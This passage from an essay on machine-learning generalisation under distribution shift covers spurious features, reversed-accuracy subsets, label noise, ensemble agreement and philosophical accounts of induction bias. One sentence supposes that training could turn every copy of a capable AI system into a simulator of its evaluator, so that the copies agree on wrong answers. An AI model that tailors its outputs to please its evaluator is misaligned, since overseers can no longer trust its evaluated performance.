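When the background is half as strong a cue, the accuracy of the classifier that relies on it falls by 6.5 points but is still higher than the other classifier's. On a benchmark with this shift, higher familiar accuracy would go with higher unfamiliar accuracy, and nobody would notice the reliance on background until the background became uninformative or reversed.

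If DomainBed's test domains leave shortcuts partly useful, then ERM's good performance there is weak evidence against methods such as IRM, which were meant for harsher shifts. Those methods might still not outperform ERM on better benchmarks.

Whether a benchmark is "misspecified" depends on its purpose. A dataset in which the background still helps is a bad test of whether a model relies on spurious features, but it could be a good sample of the shifts that will occur in use. Someone whose new data resemble the second row of the table should use the background. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change the relations in the data. These make informative tests, but they can't be used to estimate how often such changes happen.

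### Subsets where the line reverses

A good average can also hide a reversal within a benchmark. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for such reversals with a method called OODSelect.

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar domains, and measure each one's familiar accuracy.
2. Record which models label each unfamiliar example correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with familiar accuracy.
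4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset found with a correlation of about $-0.3$ or lower. Models with higher familiar accuracy tend to do worse on these examples.

| Dataset | Unfamiliar examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
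| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The X-ray result is the most surprising. The models learned from four collections of X-rays to decide whether an image shows any abnormality, and were tested on a fifth. Familiar and unfamiliar accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 across all the test images, but $-0.60$ on the selected 55,000.

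Both can be true because gains on the remaining 23% of images can outweigh losses on the larger subset. Suppose a better model loses one percentage point of accuracy on the 77% and gains 12 points on the rest. Its overall accuracy rises by about two points.

The controls partly address the objection that a search through 71,433 images for a bad subset will find one. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the most frequently misclassified images, so the method does not simply collect hard or mislabelled cases. The reversal also appeared in models not used in the search, though it was weaker when they came from different architecture families. Patients without an abnormality made up 39% of the subset and 38% overall, which counts against the explanation that better models call more images abnormal and so lose accuracy on healthy patients.

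The correlation of $-0.60$ could accompany a small loss of accuracy, because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. The subset also may not match any group a hospital would recognise. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found that some clinical features, including certain pleural conditions, occurred at a different rate in the subset, but when they used AI-generated captions to describe the subsets of ordinary photographs, the results were inconsistent.

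They also discuss the reply that a correlation which holds in aggregate isn't spurious, because it isn't a mistake to use a feature that helps on average in the new data. This is a fair reply for someone who cares only about total accuracy. It is much less persuasive for the patients in the reversed subset, who do worse under the model the hospital would choose based on average accuracy.

These findings support the claim that harmful spurious features are common, which is the starting point of the case for varied data. They give less support to varied data as the remedy, since OODSelect needs labelled examples from the new distribution to find the subsets. Vision-language models that had not been trained on these tasks did not show the reversal, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this as a success for broad pretraining, because both the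 "familiar" and the "unfamiliar" images may be new to such a model, or it may have seen both in pretraining.

An earlier paper, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), found that some whole datasets show other patterns, including inverse correlations, when researchers include a more diverse set of models. A linear trend can therefore depend on which models are compared, as well as on the data.

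### Mislabelled examples

The relationship between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy can also reverse because of how far one minimises training error. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 image networks on satellite photographs whose labels correlated with the region of the world. In one version, they also corrupted each label with probability 0.5.

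Among networks that fitted the training set perfectly, familiar and unfamiliar accuracy had their usual positive relation when labels were clean, but a negative one when labels were noisy. If training on noisy labels stopped before the networks had memorised the noise, or other settings prevented a perfect fit, the relation was positive again, though weaker than with clean labels. On coloured digits, the relation was also positive at low noise and negative at high noise.

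To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use irrelevant details of the example, because the real signal points to the right label. Suppose a linear classifier puts a weight of 0.1 on each of $k$ irrelevant features. If a new environment moves each feature by one unit in the harmful direction, the score changes by $0.1k$. The classifier then gets an example wrong once $k$ exceeds 50, if the example's score started 5 units on the correct side of the boundary. The irrelevant features mostly cancel out on familiar data, so the damage is hard to see there.

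Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on error on unfamiliar data that grows with the number of irrelevant features a model uses. In their linear experiments, more training data raised familiar accuracy at every noise level but lowered unfamiliar accuracy when labels were noisy, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. This is a problem for anyone who plans to rely on more data alone. But noise in half the labels is extreme, and spurious features without noise did not reverse the positive relationship between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy in these experiments. Stopping training early is an easy remedy, but it is a bias towards functions that do not fit every example, so its success supports the case for simplicity as much as it counts against plain ERM.

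### Whether disagreement gives a warning

If copies of a model diverge on unfamiliar inputs, engineers could train several and treat disagreement as a sign that the training data didn't determine the answer, without needing labels from the new distribution. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes an earlier finding that makes this idea more precise. When networks' accuracy on new data plotted against their accuracy on familiar data falls on a line, the rate at which pairs of networks agree falls on a line with the same slope and intercept. Engineers can then use agreement on unlabelled new data to estimate accuracy on it.

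The paper also found that agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly when there were no spurious correlations, but was higher than accuracy when there were, which made the estimate too optimistic. For example, two networks that have both learned to recognise ships by the sea will agree that a seagull over the water is a ship. *ODP Bench* (2025) benchmarks methods for predicting accuracy on new data, including agreement. Most of the methods did well on synthetic corruptions, but they generally failed on natural shifts.

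Averaging the copies' answers has the same weakness. Suppose five classifiers are each wrong 30% of the time. A majority vote is wrong about 16% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if they all make the same errors. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) found that combining networks helps mainly on images whose misleading features point weakly to several classes, rather than on images whose misleading feature points to one class, as a sea background does to "ship".

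Rocha and colleagues give a recent example of ensemble members failing together. The task was to learn a radial chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from a centre, and predict its value far outside the training region. A ReLU network extrapolates in straight lines far from its training data, whatever its random seed, so the ensembles failed on distant queries while remaining confident.

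A model that recovered the exact rule could determine the answer to 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone. The ensembles were confident when wrong. Methods that measure uncertainty by distance from the training data did no better, because they rated the distant queries as the most uncertain, including those whose answers could be determined.

Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence in its answers can be reliable only when the model uses the correct underlying rule. The example supports a narrower conclusion, because the 56.3% figure is relative to a class of rules that contains the chirp, and the training data cannot establish that this class is the right one.

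Disagreement between copies is good evidence that training left a question open, as it did for BERT on swapped sentences, but agreement shows only that the copies share a bias. This asymmetry matters for all four views. If a preference for simple features makes every copy rely on a digit printed beside a vehicle, or if training turns every copy of a capable system into a simulator of its evaluator, the copies will agree on the wrong answer, and their agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the answer is right.

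Engineers can try to make an ensemble less uniform. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) study methods that look for several hypotheses which fit the training data but rely on different features. For the bird and car photographs, such a method might return one classifier that uses shape and another that uses background. Their disagreement on a bird in a street would reveal an ambiguity that 50 ordinary copies might not reveal, though someone would still have to say which classifier is right.

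## Whether the missing assumption can itself be learned from data

To identify a bird in a street, most people would trust a classifier that uses shape over one that uses background, because they have learned from experience that shape is a better guide to what an animal is. A learner might acquire the same preference from earlier tasks. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and pretraining and biological evolution both look like examples of it. If it works, data from earlier tasks determines the choice that training error on the current task leaves open.

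### When environments are themselves a random sample

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) over many training environments gives low average error on new environments if the training and new environments are all drawn independently from one distribution. Arjovsky defends ERM under this condition. Hospitals picked at random from one population would meet it.

A learner can also choose a bias from data if past and future tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution. If there are a million candidate biases, and a bad one is defined as one that leads to a poor classifier on more than 5% of tasks, the proof for finite classes can be applied to tasks instead of photographs. It shows that 369 past tasks are enough for 99% confidence that no bad bias led to good classifiers on all of them.

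The i.i.d. assumption therefore now applies to tasks, and so does the tie argument. If two biases give the same results on every task the population can produce, but different results on some other task, no number of past tasks will distinguish between them.

Arjovsky calls the assumption a strong limitation in many real settings. A recommendation service, for instance, changes what it offers as it learns from its users. This changes how later users behave, so past environments affect future ones.

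Even when the assumption holds, there are usually few environments. Let $D$ be a possible distribution over environments, and let $S_1, \ldots, S_E$ be the datasets from $E$ of them. Arjovsky works out what an ideal Bayesian would believe about $D$:

$$\Pr(D\mid S_1,\ldots,S_E)\;\propto\;\Pr(D)\prod_{j=1}^{E}\Pr(S_j\mid D).$$

With thousands of environments, the product outweighs the starting belief $\Pr(D)$, but with two it may not. In the river example, the training sites had meters with sensitivities of 10 and 20. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow account of the sites has sensitivities spread evenly between 0 and 30, while a wide account has them normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 100, so that half the meters run backwards. The two observed sensitivities are about 72 times as likely under the narrow account. Someone who began with even odds would accept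 that account and keep using the meter. Someone who began 1,000 to 1 in favour of the wide account would still favour it by 14 to 1, and would drop the meter. Twenty sites with sensitivities between 0 and 30 would lead both of them to accept the narrow account.

Ordinary design choices don't provide a starting belief that helps here. Choosing a network architecture limits which rules can hold in each environment but, as Arjovsky notes, does not specify how the rules in different environments relate. MAML, a popular meta-learning method, goes further by looking for starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent give low error in every training environment. In the river example, those weights suit a sensitivity between 10 and 20, so they are a poor start for a site where the sensitivity is $-200$.

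### The no-free-lunch result for sequences of tasks

Ebtekar and colleagues ask what past tasks can teach a learner that assumes nothing about how tasks relate. They give the learner the correct output for every input in each past task, not just for a sample. There are $N$ tasks, each a function from $n$ inputs to $k$ outputs, and the learner has seen the first $m$. Then $k^{(N-m)n}$ sequences of tasks fit what it has seen, and the same number of these, $k^{(N-m-1)n}$, continue with each possible function as the next task.

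The proof reuses the counting proposition for single functions.

1. There are $k^n$ possible functions, so give each one a number.
2. The whole sequence of tasks is now a single function, which takes the position of a task and returns the number of the function at that position.
3. This larger function has $N$ inputs and $k^n$ outputs, and the learner has seen $m$ of its values. The counting proposition says that the functions which fit divide evenly among the $k^n$ possible values at the next position.

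The red-pixel example has four kinds of photograph, a cat or a dog with a red or a yellow pixel. There are 16 ways to assign two labels to them, and in four of these the label does not depend on the pixel. Suppose the label did not depend on the pixel in any of 100 past tasks. The same is true of the next task in a quarter of the task sequences that fit this experience, which is the same share as before the learner had seen any tasks.

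Like the original count, this one gives a failure rate only if every continuation is equally likely. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, answers that rejecting this assumption does not help, because a similar theorem holds for prior distributions over target functions. If one algorithm beats another under some priors, it must do correspondingly worse under the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that weighting the priors equally also needs a justification.

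The regress does not depend on how that dispute ends. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes the more general point that someone must also choose any procedure for judging whether a formal framework is adequate.

### A toy model of evolution

Ebtekar and colleagues use a simple model to test whether evolution, which began with microbes that presumably knew very little, escapes the regress. Each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function that maps each of the numbers 0 to 18 to one of those numbers. Every day, all the creatures receive the same number, and a creature survives only if it returns that number unchanged. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11.

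If the starting population contains all functions in equal proportions, one creature in 6,859 survives the three days. All the survivors are right about 4, 8 and 11, but only one in 19 of them is right about the new number on day four, the same rate as on day one. Selection removed the creatures that failed without making the survivors any more likely to be right about other numbers.

A small bias in the starting population changes this. Suppose that one creature in a thousand computes $f_1(x) = x$ and the rest are as before. After three days, these creatures make up 87% of the survivors, and 88% of the population survives day four. If the favoured creatures instead compute $f_2$, the cubic from the counting example that agrees with $f_1$ only at 4, 8 and 11, they also take over the population, but they all die on day four. Only 0.7% of the population survives that day, far below the chance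 rate of 5.3%.

Selection strengthened whichever bias was there at the start. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution began with a helpful bias, because randomly arranged molecules form simple computing machines more often than complicated ones. On this view, evolution gave animals a good bias by building on one already present in chemistry.

Pretraining can also teach a network a great deal about which patterns recur, but the network needs some inductive bias before it reads the first example. Ebtekar and colleagues make this point about networks that predicted unfamiliar sequences well after training on the output of random computer programs. That training data didn't determine how the networks would behave on new inputs, so it can't fully explain their success.

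### Solomonoff induction with access to existing information

If a learner must have some bias before it sees data, perhaps one bias is better justified than the others. Ebtekar and colleagues argue for a version of Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits by combining the predictions of every possible computer program, giving shorter programs more weight.

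A simple bound justifies combining programs. Define a predictor's loss on a sequence $x$ as $L(\nu, x) = \log_2 (1/\nu(x))$, where $\nu(x)$ is the probability it gave to the whole sequence. A mixture that gives predictor $\nu_i$ a weight of $w_i$ assigns $x$ a probability of at least $w_i\nu_i(x)$, so its loss exceeds that of $\nu_i$ by at most $\log_2(1/w_i)$. If $w_i = 2^{-20}$, the mixture's loss over the entire sequence is at most 20 bits more than that of $\nu_i$, even if the sequence has a million bits and an adversary chose them.

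The standard objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by letting programs read everything the learner already has access to, which they call its information vantage point. A short program can then replace a long one that the learner can look up. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short command. The relevant measure is therefore a predictor's accessibility, meaning how short an instruction can produce it from the information at hand.

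Let $q$ be that information and $M^q$ the resulting predictor. Against any rival $\mu_p$ with code $p$, and on any sequence $x$,

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x)\;\le\; I^q(p:x) + c.$$

Here $I^q(p:x)$ is the number of bits the learner would save on $x$ if it were also given the rival's code, and $c$ depends only on the choice of reference computer. A rival can therefore outperform the learner by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks, such as next year's football results. A second theorem shows that a short program cannot be expected to produce such a rival, even with random numbers. If engineers are physical processes that a computer could simulate, they cannot invent one from the same information either.

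Unlike the usual case for simplicity, this argument doesn't claim that the world is simple. Ebtekar and colleagues agree with Goldblum and colleagues that real data and neural networks share a preference for low complexity, but they object that inferring future success from past success raises the problem of induction again. They guarantee only that no alternative the learner could realistically have used would have done much better.

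That does not guarantee good predictions after the distribution changes. Suppose the XOR rule takes 20 more bits to describe than the ordinary cat rule, and both have fit a million photographs equally well. The learner then gives the XOR rule a probability of about one in a million. If the XOR rule turns out to be right, the learner will be almost certain of the wrong answer on the first photograph with a yellow pixel. Its loss on that photograph will be about 20 bits, which the bound permits because it limits only the total loss, not when the loss occurs. Ebtekar and colleagues also do not promise that their ideal learner would ignore spurious features. If it too used water in the background to recognise waterbirds, they would conclude that the training data lacked information that people have.

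There are also objections to the theory itself.

- Nobody can run it. Solomonoff induction is incomputable, because no program can determine in general which other programs will ever produce output. Any computable substitute can lose without limit to a rival that takes about as long to run and confidently predicts the opposite.
- The constant $c$ can hide the whole dispute. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that, for sequences of any fixed length, a suitable choice of reference computer can produce any distribution at all. They reply that a sensible reference computer would give short codes to all the machines people commonly use, which is reasonable but is itself a judgement about what is sensible.
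- The bound covers only this kind of loss, which rewards a learner for expressing uncertainty. When the learner has to commit to 0 or 1 each time, an adversary can construct a sequence on which it is always wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues consider such sequences unnatural, but have not yet proved a bound that excludes them.

They describe the evidence that today's AI systems approximate this ideal as preliminary.

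### Schurz's meta-induction

Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, offers an answer that can be run as an algorithm. He accepts that nobody can prove in advance that induction is reliable. Citing its past success is circular, and someone who always bets against past patterns could argue just as circularly that this strategy has failed so far and will therefore succeed next. Schurz aims instead to show that a certain way of using induction is optimal, meaning that no available method does better in the long run.

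His proposal, meta-induction, applies induction to prediction methods. In each round, $m$ methods make a prediction and receive a score between 0 and 1. The meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of their predictions, with weights

$$w_i = \exp(\eta S_i), \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln m}{n+1}},$$

where $S_i$ is the total score of method $i$ after $n$ rounds. The average score of the meta-inductivist then falls short of the best method's by at most $1.77\sqrt{\ln m/n}$. With ten methods, that is 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and less than one point after 100,000. The result holds for every sequence of events, including one in which a clairvoyant takes part or an opponent tries to mislead the meta-inductivist. Simply copying the most successful method so far has no such guarantee, because a deceptive method can start to fail as soon as others copy it.

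Meta-induction, which has its own proof, means relying on the methods with the best record so far. Methods that project past patterns have the best record, which indirectly justifies ordinary induction.

However, meta-induction does not break ties. Suppose one method predicts that emeralds are green and another that they are grue, and both have been right about one emerald a day for the 1,000 days before January 1, 2030. Their weights are equal, so on that date the meta-inductivist predicts a colour halfway between green and blue. If emeralds stay green, the green method's weight reaches 95% after about 40 more emeralds. This is a good result for someone who sees the right answer after every prediction, but a classifier at a new hospital may never receive that feedback.

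Schurz also concedes that meta-induction can't succeed without competent methods to choose from. Its guarantee requires a convex loss, meaning that an averaged prediction never has a greater loss than the average loss of the individual predictions. Forecasters who must answer yes or no need a modified version.

Wolpert accepts the mathematics but disputes its importance. The no-free-lunch theorems compare the expected performance of algorithms in isolation, and they do not rule out guarantees about how the errors of different algorithms are correlated. Wolpert sees meta-induction as one such guarantee, already familiar from machine learning, and not as a solution to Hume's problem. He adds that scientists compare only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them, so the bounds have little bearing on how science works. Wolpert also attributes to Schurz a prior that treats all frequencies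 of an event as equally likely. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz (2023) denies this, saying that meta-induction is not bound to any particular prior. He is right that the bound assumes no prior, but meta-induction still needs a pool of methods supplied to it.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is a mistake to look for one bias that works everywhere. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume confused the claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. For example, a doctor reading a scan and an astronomer predicting an eclipse rely on different assumptions.

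This is why they justify ERM only relative to the hypothesis class that someone supplies. For a finite class, its expected risk is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}|}{2n}}$$

of the lowest risk in the class after $n$ examples. With a million rules and 10,000 examples, that is 2.6 percentage points. An algorithm that picks the rule with the most training errors comes equally close to the *highest* risk in the class. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee relative to a list of algorithms, which means that data can select a bias from a list someone has drawn up.

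This describes engineering practice better than the search for a universal bias does. An engineer who stops a classifier from using the scanner's serial number relies on knowledge of how scanners work, not on a theory of induction. But that knowledge rests on earlier inferences that required their own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this regress remains, and add that it soon leads out of machine learning and into the general problem of induction, which an algorithm doesn't have to solve to be usable.

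Sterkenburg and Grünwald's guarantees assume i.i.d. data, and they say that this assumption can be relaxed only a little. A guarantee for a new hospital therefore requires a model that includes an assumption about how hospitals differ. They also recognise that their account fits deep learning less well, because it is hard to separate the method from the model in a neural network. If an engineer never wrote down an assumption, it is hard to check whether it suits the new hospital.

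### Whether one starting bias is better justified than another

There is no real disagreement that a learner needs a starting bias. Past tasks, evolution and pretraining can all improve that bias, sometimes greatly, but only if the learner already treats some continuations of the data as more likely than others.

The dispute is about whether any starting bias deserves more trust than others. Wolpert holds that, without assumptions, no algorithm taken by itself has an advantage. Sterkenburg and Grünwald would judge a bias by what people know about the specific problem. Ebtekar and colleagues think accessibility is the only known general answer. Schurz defends a rule for combining methods but leaves open which methods to combine.

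The two general answers are more persuasive as replies to the sceptic than as practical guidance for engineers. Both show that a learner won't do much worse than the alternatives available to it, but all of those alternatives may be wrong on a new distribution.
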